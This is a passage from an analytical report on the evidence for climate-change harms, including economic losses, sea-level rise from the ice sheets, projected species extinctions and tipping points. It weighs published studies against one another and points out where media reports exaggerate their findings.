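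The Washington Free Beacon's *Apocalypse Not* presented the retraction as the end of a catastrophic prediction. The retraction did discredit the 62 percent figure, but the critics objected to this study's data and statistics, not to the idea that warming harms economies. Hsiang, one of those critics, has published large damage estimates of his own. PIK (2025) maintained in a statement to reporters that the corrected study still agrees with wider research in finding substantial economic damage, greater than the cost of ambitious climate policy. That is probably true of the research as a whole. Still, the corrected 17 percent is close to the original partly because the team, besides fixing the errors, changed how it handled trends in the Uzbek data. Outside economists should test that choice before anyone relies on the number.

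### The newest and largest estimates

Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig argued in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024) that earlier studies had missed most of the damage. Those studies compare countries within each year, so they miss any harm that affects all countries equally. Bilal and Känzig studied years when the whole planet was unusually warm, which tend to bring more extreme heat, drought and storms. They estimated that 1 degree of global warming lowers world output by 12 percent, and in a later version raised the long-run loss to over 20 percent. In *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damages of severe warming* (2025), Neal, Newell and Pitman added global conditions to existing models, which raised the projected loss by 2100 under very high emissions from about 11 percent to about 40 percent.

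If each further degree cuts world output by 12 to 20 percent, going from today's 1.4 degrees to 4 would cut it by 28 to 44 percent. The same rates imply that warming so far has made the world 16 to 27 percent poorer than it would have been. It would be surprising if other researchers had missed so large a loss, though they could have, since nobody can observe the economy of a world that didn't warm. The evidence is also thin, because there is only one global temperature series, with about sixty yearly values since 1960, and its natural swings are a few tenths of a degree at most. Some of the warm years also came close to oil shocks and financial crises, whose effects are hard to separate from those of temperature in so short a record.

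Bilal and Känzig's argument about shared shocks is a good one, and it makes estimates of single-digit losses at 4 degrees look less reliable than they did ten years ago. A loss of 10 to 40 percent of economic output at 4 degrees seems a fair reading of the current evidence. The statistics are no guide to 6 or 8 degrees, because they all come from a world that had warmed by less than 1.5 degrees.

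World output is also a poor guide to how many people die. More than 1.2 billion people live in sub-Saharan Africa, and they produce about 2 percent of the world's output at market prices. If their economies disappeared, the direct loss of world output would be smaller than the loss Nordhaus's 2016 formula gives for 4 degrees of warming.

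## Ice-sheet models and ancient shorelines: sea level

Sea level responds to warming over centuries and millennia, so records of hot and cool years are little use for estimating the harm from a higher sea. Researchers instead project sea level with models of the ocean and the ice sheets, and compare the results with shorelines from warm periods in the distant past. Both kinds of evidence support an eventual rise of several metres at 2 degrees of warming, but not by 2100.

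### Where the water comes from

Sea level rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the sea. Average sea level rose by about 20 centimetres between 1901 and 2018. The rate was about 1.4 millimetres a year for most of the twentieth century, and the Antarctic Environments Portal reports a rate of about 4.7 millimetres a year in recent years. At that rate the sea would rise another 35 centimetres by 2100.

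The table combines measurements from the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 09* (2021) with ice volumes from *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, a 2025 review by Stokes, Bamber and colleagues.

| Source | Rise caused in 2006–2018 | Rise if all of it melted |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater | 17 mm | – |
| Mountain glaciers | 7.5 mm | 0.3 m |
| Greenland | 7.5 mm | 7.4 m |
| Antarctica | 4.4 mm | 57.5 m |

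Changes in the water stored on land, such as the loss of groundwater to pumping, added another 7 millimetres to sea level. Antarctica contributed least but holds nearly 90 percent of the ice, most of it in East Antarctica. West Antarctica, which is losing ice much faster, holds enough ice to raise sea level by 5.3 metres.

The deep ocean warms slowly, so it keeps expanding long after the air stops warming. The ice sheets are kilometres thick and also melt slowly, but two feedbacks can keep them shrinking once they start. First, melting lowers the ice surface to altitudes where the air is warmer. The second feedback, marine ice-sheet instability, affects ice that rests on bedrock below sea level, as much of West Antarctica does. Where the bedrock slopes down inland, the ice edge retreats into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster, causing more retreat. Reversing the loss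 takes far longer, because ice sheets regrow only as snow builds up over tens of thousands of years.

### By 2100 and over 2,000 years

The IPCC projects a likely sea-level rise by 2100 of 0.32 to 0.62 metres under low emissions (SSP1-2.6), 0.44 to 0.76 under intermediate emissions (SSP2-4.5) and 0.63 to 1.01 under very high emissions (SSP5-8.5), compared with 1995–2014. In its projections by warming level, the rise also depends heavily on the date.

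| Warming level | Rise by 2100 | Rate in 2080–2100 | Rise over 2,000 years | Rise over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 degrees | 0.3–0.6 m | 4.3 mm a year | 2–3 m | 6–7 m |
| 2 degrees | 0.4–0.7 m | 5.5 mm a year | 2–6 m | 8–13 m |
| 3 degrees | 0.5–0.8 m | 7.9 mm a year | 4–10 m | 10–24 m |
| 4 degrees | 0.6–0.9 m | 9.9 mm a year | 12–16 m | 19–33 m |
| 5 degrees | 0.7–1.1 m | 11.8 mm a year | 19–22 m | 28–37 m |

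Warming of 4 degrees rather than 2 raises the sea in 2100 by only about 20 centimetres, but over 2,000 years it adds roughly 10 metres. The long-term difference is so large because the IPCC expects warming of 3 to 5 degrees to melt all of the West Antarctic ice sheet and nearly all of Greenland's, which together hold enough ice to raise the sea by almost 13 metres. The IPCC has low confidence in the 2,000-year figures because they come from only two modelling studies, only one of which covers 1.5 degrees. It finds limited evidence that peak warming of about 7 to 13 degrees would eventually melt all the world's land ice. Eight degrees could therefore be enough to raise the sea by more than 65 metres, though that would take many thousands of years.

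The "likely" ranges for 2100 leave up to a one-in-six chance that sea level will rise further, and they exclude the ice-sheet processes that scientists understand least. Under very high emissions, the IPCC can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. In that case, ice shelves, the floating edges of the ice sheets, break up early around Antarctica, the ice behind them becomes unstable in many places, and Greenland melts faster than projected. The IPCC has low confidence in this outcome and assigns it no probability. The outcome also depends on the very high emissions scenario, which scenario designers now consider implausible.

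### Ancient shorelines

Old beaches and coral reefs well above today's waves show that the sea was once higher, and dating fossil corals shows when. A living coral takes in uranium from seawater but almost no thorium. The uranium then decays into thorium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives the coral's age. This method works for the last few hundred thousand years. If the coral belongs to a species that grows only near the surface, its height also indicates where the sea stood.

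| Period | Warming above 1850–1900 | Sea level above today's |
|---|---|---|
| Last interglacial, about 125,000 years ago | 0.5–1.5 degrees | 5–10 m |
| Mid-Pliocene, about 3 million years ago | 2.5–4 degrees | 5–25 m |
| Early Eocene, about 50 million years ago | 10–18 degrees | 70–76 m |

The ranges are wide partly because the land has moved. It sinks under the weight of an ice sheet, rebounds when the ice melts, and rises or falls by metres as hot rock circulates far below. Researchers subtract these movements, but their corrections differ. Stokes and colleagues report that two studies from the Bahamas put sea level in the last interglacial only 1 to 4 metres above today's, and that the uncertainty has grown over the past decade.

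The last interglacial is also an inexact guide to the future, because changes in the Earth's orbit caused its warmth and the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets may have shrunk at different times. If they did, the highest sea level of that period understates how much ice the world could lose now that both are shrinking together. Still, estimates of ancient sea level, which come from entirely separate evidence, broadly agree with the long-term projections.

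The fastest well-documented sea-level rise, about 14,700 years ago, was 3.5 to 4 metres a century, around ten times the present rate. The world was then coming out of an ice age and had more ice sheets than it does now, including a huge one over North America. That rate shows how fast ice sheets can collapse, but it is better treated as an extreme case than as a forecast for Greenland and Antarctica.

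### Whether today's warming is already too much

Stokes and colleagues conclude that even 1.2 degrees of warming, if it lasts, is likely to cause several metres of sea-level rise over the coming centuries. They suggest that a safe limit for the ice sheets is about 1 degree or lower. The ice sheets were close to balance in the early 1990s, when they lost about 105 billion tonnes of ice a year, but by 2016–2020 they were losing 372 billion tonnes a year. Estimates of the warming needed to destabilise the ice sheets have come down. Early models of East Antarctica gave a threshold of 17 to 20 degrees, while recent studies suggest 2 to 3 degrees for the parts that rest below sea level. The best estimate for Greenland has fallen from 3.1 degrees to 1.5.

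The models they review support this conclusion, but the rise in them is slow. In one, which keeps the climate as it was in recent years, Antarctica alone adds around a metre by the year 3000. Another, which includes a disputed process described below, gives 1.34 metres by 2500. Greenland and the expanding ocean would add to both. The claim of several metres is therefore well supported over many centuries, but less so over the next two or three. It also depends on the warming lasting. Quickly bringing warming back below 1.5 degrees could prevent the complete loss of Greenland's ice, although West Antarctica's would be harder to restore. In one model, the West Antarctic ice sheet regrows to its present size only once the world is 1 degree colder than before industrialisation.

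Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, raised the temperature step by step in an ice-sheet model and looked for a threshold in each of 18 Antarctic basins. Crossing the first threshold, possibly at only 1 to 2 degrees of warming, leads to the loss of about 40 percent of the West Antarctic ice that rests below sea level. That would raise sea level by roughly 2 metres, according to the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Different Regions of Antarctica Have Distinct Tipping Points for Irreversible Ice Loss* (2026). Parts of East Antarctica with enough ice to add another 5 metres are at risk at 2 to 5 degrees. These results come from a single model, but they fit other evidence that some of the loss may already be under way. Winkelmann says in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study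 identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) that crossing a threshold "doesn't mean immediate collapse" and that the loss would take centuries.

### The dispute over ice cliffs

DeConto and Pollard (2016) made the most alarming projections for this century, calculating that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100, and more than 15 metres by 2500, if emissions continued unabated. In their model, meltwater runs into cracks in the ice shelves and splits them apart, leaving tall cliffs of ice at the water's edge. A cliff above a certain height collapses under its own weight. If the ice behind it is thicker, the next cliff is taller and collapses too, so the retreat sustains itself. Glaciologists call this marine ice-cliff instability.

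Nobody has seen this happen. One argument for it was that it helped models reproduce the high sea levels of past warm periods, which DeConto and Pollard used to calibrate their model. That argument is weaker if the lower estimates from the Bahamas are right. In 2021 the same researchers cut their projection under very high emissions to about 0.35 metres by 2100.

The most direct test is by Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice*. They used three ice-sheet models to study Thwaites, a glacier in West Antarctica. DeConto and Pollard had assumed that cliffs begin to fail at 80 metres above the water. Morlighem and colleagues used a newer rule, based on detailed simulations of breaking ice, in which failure begins at 135 metres. They removed the whole ice shelf at once and ran the models for a hundred years. The glacier's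 front hardly moved, because without the shelf the ice flowed up to twice as fast and thinned by 100 metres a year or more, which lowered the cliff. They then forced the glacier back into deeper water for fifty years and removed the shelf again. The front retreated slightly and stopped. A runaway retreat would have started only if ice broke off 25 times faster than it does under this rule.

The 135-metre rule may underestimate cliff collapse, as Morlighem and colleagues acknowledge, and the critical height is uncertain. *Modeling ice cliff stability using a new Mohr-Coulomb-based phase field fracture model* (2025) cites estimates from about 100 metres for cracked ice to 285 metres for intact ice. But Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, tested the original 80-metre rule in a finer-grained model and still found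 that fast-flowing glaciers soon stopped retreating. In slow-flowing areas where cliffs already exceed 80 metres, the rule predicted a retreat that isn't happening. Gudmundsson also worked on the Morlighem study, so the two are not fully independent, but the case for a cliff collapse this century now looks weak.

Cliff collapse matters most for sea level over the next few centuries. Under very high emissions, the IPCC's range for 2300 is 1.7 to 6.8 metres without cliff collapse and up to 16 metres with it. Over several thousand years, cliff collapse makes little difference to the total, and marine ice-sheet instability, an older and better-supported mechanism, could still remove much of West Antarctica's ice without it. A rise of 2 metres by 2100 doesn't depend entirely on cliff collapse either. The top 5 percent of the range based on ice-sheet experts' own estimates for that year was above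 2.3 metres.

### Who lives near the sea, and what walls can do

Stokes and colleagues cite estimates that about 230 million people live within a metre of sea level and about a billion live less than 10 metres above it. These counts are based on land elevation, so they include people protected by dikes.

Flooding becomes a problem long before land is permanently under water. By 2050, a sea level that used to occur once a century will occur at least once a year at 19 to 31 percent of the world's tide gauges, and by 2100 at 60 to 82 percent. Stokes and colleagues cite an estimate that, if nobody adapts, a rise of just 20 centimetres by 2050 would cost the 136 largest coastal cities at least a trillion dollars a year in flood damage. This is a poor forecast for rich cities, which have good reason to build defences that cost less than the damage, but it is more realistic for cities that can't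 raise the money.

The rate of sea-level rise may matter more than the total. The IPCC suggests that a rise of 10 to 20 millimetres a year would make it hard to complete projects that take decades to plan and build. In its central projections, the rate reaches 10 millimetres a year late this century with about 4 degrees of warming, and stays well below that with 2 degrees.

Millions of people in the Netherlands, a rich delta country, already live below sea level. Another metre of sea-level rise would be expensive for them but manageable. At 5 or 10 metres, they would depend on enormous walls and on pumping whole rivers up to the sea, and one failure could flood a city. Bangladesh has far less money per person, and so many large rivers cross its delta that no single barrier could close it off. Much of its land is farmland, which is home to millions of people but harder to justify defending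 because it is worth less than a city. Low coral islands are even harder to protect because they have long shorelines and few people, and seawater can seep up through the porous rock behind a wall and spoil the drinking water. Some could become unlivable with a rise of a metre or less.

### Many metres, but not by 2100

Good evidence supports the claim that 2 degrees of warming could eventually raise the sea by several metres, but almost no evidence supports a rise that large by 2100. People make this mistake about Thwaites Glacier more than about any other place. The Daily Climate's *Thwaites Glacier faces faster melting, could worsen sea level rise* reported that the glacier's retreat could raise seas "by up to six feet by 2100". According to ARY News' *Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier losing grip as cracks outpace melting* (2025), the glacier holds enough ice to raise seas by about two feet.

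In October 2026 UC Irvine (2026) announced a model in which warm seawater reaches further under Thwaites Glacier. In the model, the glacier adds up to 30 millimetres to sea level by 2100 even without more warming, twice as much as earlier estimates. NASA (2026), whose scientists helped build the model, said the doubling occurs in some simulations. Two weeks later The Energy Mix published *Thwaites Is a Runaway Climate Disaster* (2026). The headline may prove right over the next few centuries, since the region around Thwaites holds enough ice to raise sea level by more than 3 metres, but the model's highest figure for 2100 is little more than an inch.

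A summary of Stokes and colleagues' review also overstates its findings. The summary, posted by CliC, an international polar research group, says that even if the world holds warming to 1.5 degrees, the sea will be rising by a centimetre a year by the end of the century, faster than nations could build defences. The review says only that such a rate might occur by then if the recent acceleration continues, and that adapting to it would be a challenge. The IPCC's central estimate for 1.5 degrees is less than half that rate.

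Rising seas can still add a great deal to a global catastrophe. They could destroy ports and some of the world's most productive rice land, use up money that countries need for other emergencies, and force hundreds of millions of people to move, which might lead to conflicts. But most of this would happen slowly. If the sea took a thousand years to rise by 10 metres, the billion people now living below that height would have to leave at an average of a million a year, though storms would force many of them out suddenly.

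Sea-level rise alone can't cause human extinction. If all the ice melted, the sea would be roughly 70 metres higher, and most of the world's land is above that. The fastest rise in the record was 4 centimetres a year, 14,700 years ago, and people lived through it, although they had no cities then.

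## Species studies and fossils: extinctions in nature

Warming can wipe out wild species at levels that people would survive, because people can protect themselves with things like sea walls and air conditioning. Current projections put about 3 percent of species at risk of extinction at 2 degrees and about 15 percent at a little over 4 degrees. For 6 or 8 degrees, the main evidence is the fossil record, in which rapid warming sometimes coincided with mass extinction. Those ancient events are weak evidence that humanity would die out, though people who expect this often cite them, because the world was different then and the losses were of wild species.

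### How researchers project extinctions

Most projections start with a map of where a species lives now. Researchers compare the map with temperature and rainfall to identify the climates the species lives in, then use a climate model to estimate where those climates will be later in the century. They also assume how far the species can travel. A bird may follow its climate north, but a frog on a mountain can climb only as far as the top. If the suitable area that the species can reach shrinks far enough, they count it as at risk of extinction.

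*Climate change extinctions*, a 2024 paper by the ecologist Mark Urban, combined 485 studies containing more than 5.5 million projections. Over 80 percent of the studies used this kind of range map.

| Warming level | Species at risk | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 degrees | 1.6% | 1.2–1.9% |
| 1.5 degrees | 1.8% | 1.5–2.3% |
| 2 degrees | 2.7% | 2.2–3.3% |
| 2.7 degrees | about 5% | – |
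| 4.3 degrees | 14.9% | 11.6–18.8% |
| 5.4 degrees | 29.7% | 23.0–37.1% |

Extinction risk is highest for species that cannot move elsewhere. Averaged over all the scenarios, the risk is 7.6 percent for species in general, but 14.8 percent on mountains, 12 percent on islands and 10.5 percent in fresh water. Amphibians face a higher risk than average, and birds a lower one.

The estimated share of species at risk depends more on the method than the narrow ranges in the table suggest. It is 11.3 percent in models that assume species can't move and 5.9 percent in models that assume they can move without limit. Models that calculate survival from a species' biology, such as the heat it can tolerate, give 4.1 percent. An older approach, which estimates how much habitat will disappear and applies the general rule that smaller areas hold fewer species, gives 27.4 percent.

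Range maps can overstate the danger because a species may tolerate climates where it doesn't live now, if a competitor, a river or a farm keeps it out. Maps on a coarse grid also miss cool gullies and shaded slopes where a small population could survive. But range maps can also understate the danger. Most leave out the effects that species have on one another, and the models that include these effects give a risk of about 13 percent. Researchers also rarely model the rarest species, which probably face the greatest danger, because there are too few sightings to draw a map. For that reason Urban regards the totals as a lower bound. That may be right, but nobody has measured how far the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

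### Why the IPCC's figures differ

The chapter on land and freshwater life in the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report* gives a median of 10 percent of species at high risk of extinction at 2 degrees, 13 percent at 4 and 15 percent at 5. Its upper estimates are 18, 39 and 48 percent. The IPCC's median is nearly four times Urban's figure at 2 degrees, but well below Urban's curve at 5.

Much of the gap between the IPCC's and Urban's estimates at 2 degrees probably comes from how they weight studies. The notes to the IPCC's *Global assessment of species' extinction risks under different levels of warming* list 178 estimates, 126 of them from Urban's 2015 review. The IPCC gave each estimate equal weight, whether it covered ten species or ten thousand, while Urban's new analysis gives more weight to studies of many species. Researchers often choose species they already expect to be vulnerable, and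 Urban found that such studies report higher risks, so a small study of mountain frogs can raise an unweighted median. At high temperatures, Urban's estimates are higher than the IPCC's because his curve bends sharply upwards above 3 degrees, while the IPCC's medians rise almost in a straight line.

The meaning of "at risk" also varies. In the IPCC's chart, a species is at very high risk if it loses more than 80 percent of the area with a suitable climate, or if a biological model projects its extinction. The IPCC's *Percent of species of different groups classified as being at risk* also shows results for a looser test, a loss of more than 50 percent of that area. By that test, the share of species at risk passes 20 percent at about 2 degrees of warming.

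Readers mostly see the upper estimates. An IPCC text for the public says that current projections put about 18 percent of land species at high risk at 2 degrees, but omits the chapter's median of 10 percent. La Prensa Latina's *Almost 50% of animals, plants could be at risk of extinction* used the 48 percent estimate for 5 degrees in its headline, and its first sentence applied the number to ecosystems instead of species.

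### "At risk" and "extinct"

If the Earth has 10 million species, Urban's estimate of 1.6 percent implies that today's warming threatens 160,000 of them with extinction. Biologists have recorded only 19 extinctions since the 1960s to which climate change contributed. In most of those cases its role was uncertain, or smaller than that of habitat loss or invasive species. The IPCC is stricter and names three documented cases of extinction or near-extinction: a Costa Rican toad that vanished after severe droughts, a small rodent whose low island in the Torres Strait was repeatedly flooded by the sea, and a white possum in Queensland. Researchers searched intensively for the possum after a heatwave in 2005 and had found two by 2009.

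A species can lose the climate it needs long before its last member dies. Old trees, for example, may stand for centuries in a place where their seedlings no longer survive. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt, and Urban writes that they can take years to millennia to appear. The delay gives people time to cool the planet, protect a habitat or move a population. It also makes the projections very hard to check, because a count of 19 is consistent with both a large extinction debt and a method that overestimates extinctions. Biologists have also described only a fraction of all species, so many could disappear unrecorded.

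Local losses are easier to observe. The IPCC reports that climate change had wiped out at least one local population in 47 percent of 976 species studied. This is good evidence that warming pushes species out of places, an assumption behind the range maps, but a species that disappears from one place may be thriving nearby.

### Coral reefs

Coral reefs are the best-supported case of an ecosystem in serious trouble at or below 2 degrees. Reef-building corals get most of their food from algae that live inside them. In unusually warm water they expel the algae and turn white, a process called bleaching. They starve if the heat lasts.

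The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network (GCRMN) published its latest assessment in August 2026, based on surveys of 36,886 sites. Xinhua's *Marine heatwaves leave coral reefs less time to recover* (2026) reports that living hard coral covered an average of 30.2 percent of the surveyed reefs in 1980–2009 and 27.3 percent in 2020–2024. That is a loss of about a tenth, much less than descriptions of reefs as dead suggest. GCRMN's *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026) reports that cover recovered by about 6 percent between 2017 and 2019.

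Corals have less time to recover between bleaching events than they used to. Worldwide bleaching happened about once a decade, but since 2010 it has happened every five or six years, and many corals need at least five years to reach breeding age. The most recent event ran from 2023 to 2025, so the 2020–2024 average includes only part of the damage. The IPCC's *Fact sheet* on biodiversity reports, with very high confidence, that reefs are at risk of widespread decline by mid-century even under low emissions, which lead to about 2 degrees of warming or slightly less. Many reefs would then wear away faster than corals could rebuild them. Some coral species would probably survive in cooler or deeper water, but fish would lose the shelter of the reef and coasts would lose a natural breakwater.

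### Warm periods and mass extinctions

Few species studies go beyond 5 degrees, so the fossil record has to serve as evidence for hotter worlds. One warming of about the right size happened around 56 million years ago, at the boundary between the Paleocene and Eocene epochs, when a huge release of carbon warmed the Earth by about 5 or 6 degrees over some thousands of years. It did surprisingly little harm. Many of the tiny shelled organisms on the deep-sea floor died out, but on land, mammals, including early relatives of horses and primates, spread across the northern continents.

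The end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, is the usual counterexample. Volcanoes in Siberia released enormous amounts of gas, and the tropical sea surface warmed by about 10 degrees. Kaiho (2022), in *Relationship between extinction magnitude and climate change*, cites losses of 80 to 86 percent of marine species and estimates that 97 percent of four-limbed land animals died out. Kaiho also calculates that this warming corresponds to about 14 degrees for the whole planet, nearly twice the highest level people usually discuss.

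In *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions*, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for the temperature change at which mass extinctions begin. They divided the period from 450 to 15 million years ago into 45 intervals of about 10 million years. For each interval, they estimated the largest temperature change, mostly from the chemistry of fossils from tropical and subtropical seas, and compared it with the extinction rate of marine animals. Larger temperature changes went with higher extinction rates (a correlation of 0.63). The temperature changed by at least about 5.2 degrees, and faster than 10 degrees per million years, in all five of the great mass extinctions and in no other interval. The researchers concluded that warming of 5.2 degrees above the pre-industrial level, at present rates, would probably cause a mass extinction of similar size.

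The threshold is stated more precisely than the data behind it justify. The table compares the temperature changes that Song and colleagues used with Kaiho's. Both sets are for the surface of warm seas, and a minus sign means cooling.

| Extinction | Million years ago | Song and colleagues | Kaiho | Marine species lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 444 | −8.4 | +7 | 68–77% |
| Late Devonian | 372 | −5.2 | −5 | 42–69% |
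| End-Permian | 252 | over +10 | +10 | 80–86% |
| End-Triassic | 201 | +7.4 | −6 | 70–73% |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | −5.2 | −7 | 68–72% |

The 5.2 degree figure comes from the two smallest temperature changes on Song and colleagues' list. Both were coolings, and one followed the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The smallest warming on the list is 7.4 degrees. The two analyses differ on whether the climate warmed or cooled during the end-Triassic and end-Ordovician extinctions, because temperatures swung several times and each analysis uses a different swing.

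Kaiho also objects that Song and colleagues treated a change in sea temperature as a change in the global average, the measure governments use. Land warms more than the sea, so a threshold of 5.2 degrees at the sea surface corresponds to about 7 degrees globally in Kaiho's conversion. That conversion comes from a model of the aftermath of an asteroid impact, in which land temperatures change 2.2 times as much as sea temperatures. With the ratio of 1.5 that climate models give for this century, the threshold would be about 6 degrees globally.

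Kaiho's analysis finds that a major extinction takes about 9 degrees of global warming in the sea and more than 7 among land animals. These thresholds look uncertain, because only three of the events Kaiho uses were warmings, at about 6, 10 and 14 degrees globally. The mildest, around 260 million years ago, killed 11 percent of marine species and 38 percent of four-limbed land animals. A marine threshold anywhere between 6 and 10 degrees could fit these data, so we can't tell from the fossils whether 8 degrees would cause a mass extinction in the sea.

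### Warming and oxygen in the ocean

Penn and Deutsch (2022), in *Avoiding ocean mass extinction from climate warming*, modelled how heat kills marine animals. Warm water holds less oxygen, and warming slows the currents that carry oxygen to the deep sea. Warmer animals also burn energy faster, so they need more oxygen. A species can't live where the water supplies less oxygen than it needs. They calculated how much habitat each type of animal would lose, and estimated from the end-Permian record that a type dies out once it loses 50 to 70 percent of its habitat.

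In the model, a mass extinction comparable to the end-Permian one occurs by 2300 if emissions keep rising through this century and stay very high afterwards. Scientific American reported that this case assumes as much as 5 degrees of warming by 2100, and more afterwards. It therefore depends on emissions that scenario designers now call implausible. If warming were kept to about 2 degrees, around 4 percent of marine species would die out, according to the NZ Herald. Polar species are in the most danger because they have no colder water to move to, while many tropical species could survive by moving away from the equator.

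The mechanism is well understood, and it reproduces the pattern of the end-Permian losses, which were also worse near the poles. The size of the losses is much less certain. Pinsky and Fredston note in *A stark future for ocean life* that the model represents all marine life using measurements from a few dozen species. They add that biologists have very little data on how much habitat a marine species can lose before it goes extinct, because most of the marine extinctions people have caused so far came from overexploitation, not climate change. Wait reports in *Unchecked global emissions on track to initiate mass extinction of marine life* that climate change affects 45 percent of the marine species now at risk but ranks fifth among the threats to them, behind overfishing, shipping, coastal building and pollution.

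### Would it happen again?

The argument that a given amount of warming will cause a mass extinction because it did before assumes that warming caused the earlier one. Eruptions on the scale of those in Siberia also caused acid rain, damaged the ozone layer and dimmed the sun. Kaiho notes that the largest eruptions released the most of every gas, so extinctions would track temperature even if acid rain or darkness was the real cause. The warming at the start of the Eocene supports this possibility. Kaiho attributes it to volcanoes under the ocean floor, which could not throw sulphur into the upper atmosphere, and finds no significant marine extinction apart from losses on the deep-sea floor. Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide without most of these other effects, though carbon dioxide also makes the sea more acidic. The best evidence that warming can be enough is Penn and Deutsch's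 model, in which heat and loss of oxygen cause a mass extinction without sulphur.

Present warming looks worse when judged by its speed. Human-caused warming of 0.27 degrees a decade is equivalent to 27,000 degrees per million years, thousands of times Song and colleagues' threshold. But the rates in that study are averages over long periods, which hide short bursts. On Kaiho's dating, the end-Permian warming took about 20,000 years, an average of 0.005 degrees a decade. *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record* corrects for this smoothing and finds that warming at the end of the Permian and at the start of the Eocene was probably faster than today's at times, for decades at least. The popular claim that the Earth has never warmed this fast may therefore well be wrong. Today's warming is still much faster than the long-run average of either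 event, and that average matters for trees and corals that take generations to move.

The Eocene event also began in a world that was already hot and had little ice, so few species depended on the cold. Today's polar and mountain species do depend on it, which makes them much more vulnerable to warming. But today's oceans are cool and mostly rich in oxygen, so they can warm further before animals begin to suffocate.

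Habitat loss may be the most important difference between past warming and warming today. When the climate warmed 56 million years ago, mammals could move to cooler places through unbroken forest, whereas mammals today would have to cross farmland, motorways and cities. The studies in Urban's review that included land use did not project higher extinction risks than the rest, but Urban attributes this to their assumptions about future land policy. The result is therefore not good evidence that farmland doesn't hinder movement.

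If warming of 6 to 8 degrees lasts, a third or more of all species seem likely to go extinct, based on the trend in Urban's projections. Losing three-quarters of marine species, roughly the scale of the five great extinctions, is possible over several centuries but not established.

### From lost species to human survival

People depend on wild species, and warming has already damaged some of what they provide. The IPCC has high confidence that marine heatwaves have caused regional fisheries and fish farms to collapse, and that warming has helped diseases carried by insects and ticks spread into the high Arctic and the mountains of Nepal. Land ecosystems absorb between a quarter and two-fifths of the carbon dioxide people emit, and nothing people have built could replace that.

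It is hard to show that climate change has harmed people's food supply or health by causing a species to decline. The IPCC says this, and adds that models linking whole food webs to ecosystem functions are at an early stage. Pollination is one example. At 3.2 degrees of warming, about 12 percent of pollinator species would be at very high risk of extinction. Wheat, rice and maize, the world's main source of calories, don't need insects, so they would survive even a severe loss of bees. Many fruits, nuts and vegetables do need them, so such a loss would leave people with a poorer and more expensive diet. How many people would fall ill depends on which pollinators disappeared and whether others pollinated the same crops.

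The bleakest projections come from models of chained extinctions, in which a predator dies out because its prey has gone. Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw simulated many virtual Earths with invented species that feed on one another, and found that warming eliminated far more species than heat alone would have killed. Such extinctions do happen, since a butterfly whose caterpillars eat only one plant can't outlive that plant. But the size of the effect depends on how much of its food a species can lose before it dies out and how easily it can switch to other food. Modellers have to assume most of this, because biologists have recorded few real food webs in enough detail. In Urban's review, models of real species that include such interactions raise the average extinction risk from 7.6 to 13 percent, a serious increase but far short of total collapse. Food webs also did not collapse during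 the warming at the start of the Eocene.

People are also less likely than most animals to starve when other species die out. They can eat almost anything, live on every continent and get most of their calories from a handful of crops they grow themselves. The extinction of a third of wild species would be an immense and permanent loss, and it would do the most harm where people live by fishing, herding or gathering. It would threaten everyone only if it also made farming collapse, through pests, ruined soils or failing water supplies, and no study has estimated how likely that is at 6 or 8 degrees.

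## Tipping points and runaway warming

Scientists don't expect runaway warming to begin at about 2 degrees, though some people believe that natural feedbacks will then keep heating the planet whatever people do. The novelist Jonathan Franzen wrote in *The New Yorker* that scientists and policymakers agree on such a "point of no return". Science Feedback's *2°C is not known to be a "point of no return"* rated his claim misleading because scientists don't hold that view.

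The belief in runaway warming combines three ideas. There is good evidence that parts of the climate can change state once they pass a threshold, and that some feedbacks add to warming. The third idea is warming that continues without limit, which fossil fuels almost certainly can't cause.

### Feedbacks that add up to a limit

If nothing else changed, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by only 1.2 degrees, because a warmer planet gives off more heat to space. But warming also adds water vapour to the air and reduces the cloud and sea ice that reflect sunlight. Suppose these feedbacks add half a degree for each degree of warming. That half degree then adds a quarter, the quarter adds an eighth, and the series ends at twice the original warming. Hansen (2026), in *Runaway Climate*, gives the general formula:

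total warming = 1.2 degrees / (1 − g)

The gain, g, is the warming that feedbacks add for each degree of total warming. A gain of 0.6 gives the usual estimate of climate sensitivity, 3 degrees. Hansen, who thinks the climate is more sensitive, puts the gain at 0.7 to 0.75. Total warming stays limited as long as the gain is below 1.

A tipping element is a part of the climate system that keeps changing by itself once it passes a threshold. In an explainer on his team's research, Armstrong McKay (2022) compares this to pushing a ball up a seesaw. If the pushing stops before the pivot, the ball rolls back, but beyond the pivot it rolls on unaided. Most tipping elements add little to global warming when they pass their thresholds. For example, a rainforest could permanently turn into savanna and add only a tenth of a degree.

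### Where the thresholds are

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed more than 220 papers and listed 16 tipping elements, including the ice sheets and coral reefs. The table shows most of the others.

| Element | Threshold, degrees (range) | Years to complete (range) | Effect on global temperature, degrees |
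|---|---|---|---|
| Permafrost, abrupt local thaw | 1.5 (1–2.3) | 200 (100–300) | +0.04 per degree by 2100 |
| Sinking of water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8 (1.1–3.8) | 10 (5–50) | −0.5 |
| Mountain glaciers | 2 (1.5–3) | 200 (50–1,000) | +0.08 |
| Amazon rainforest dieback | 3.5 (2–6) | 100 (50–200) | +0.1 to +0.2 |
| Permafrost, large-scale collapse | 4 (3–6) | 50 (10–300) | +0.2 to +0.4 |
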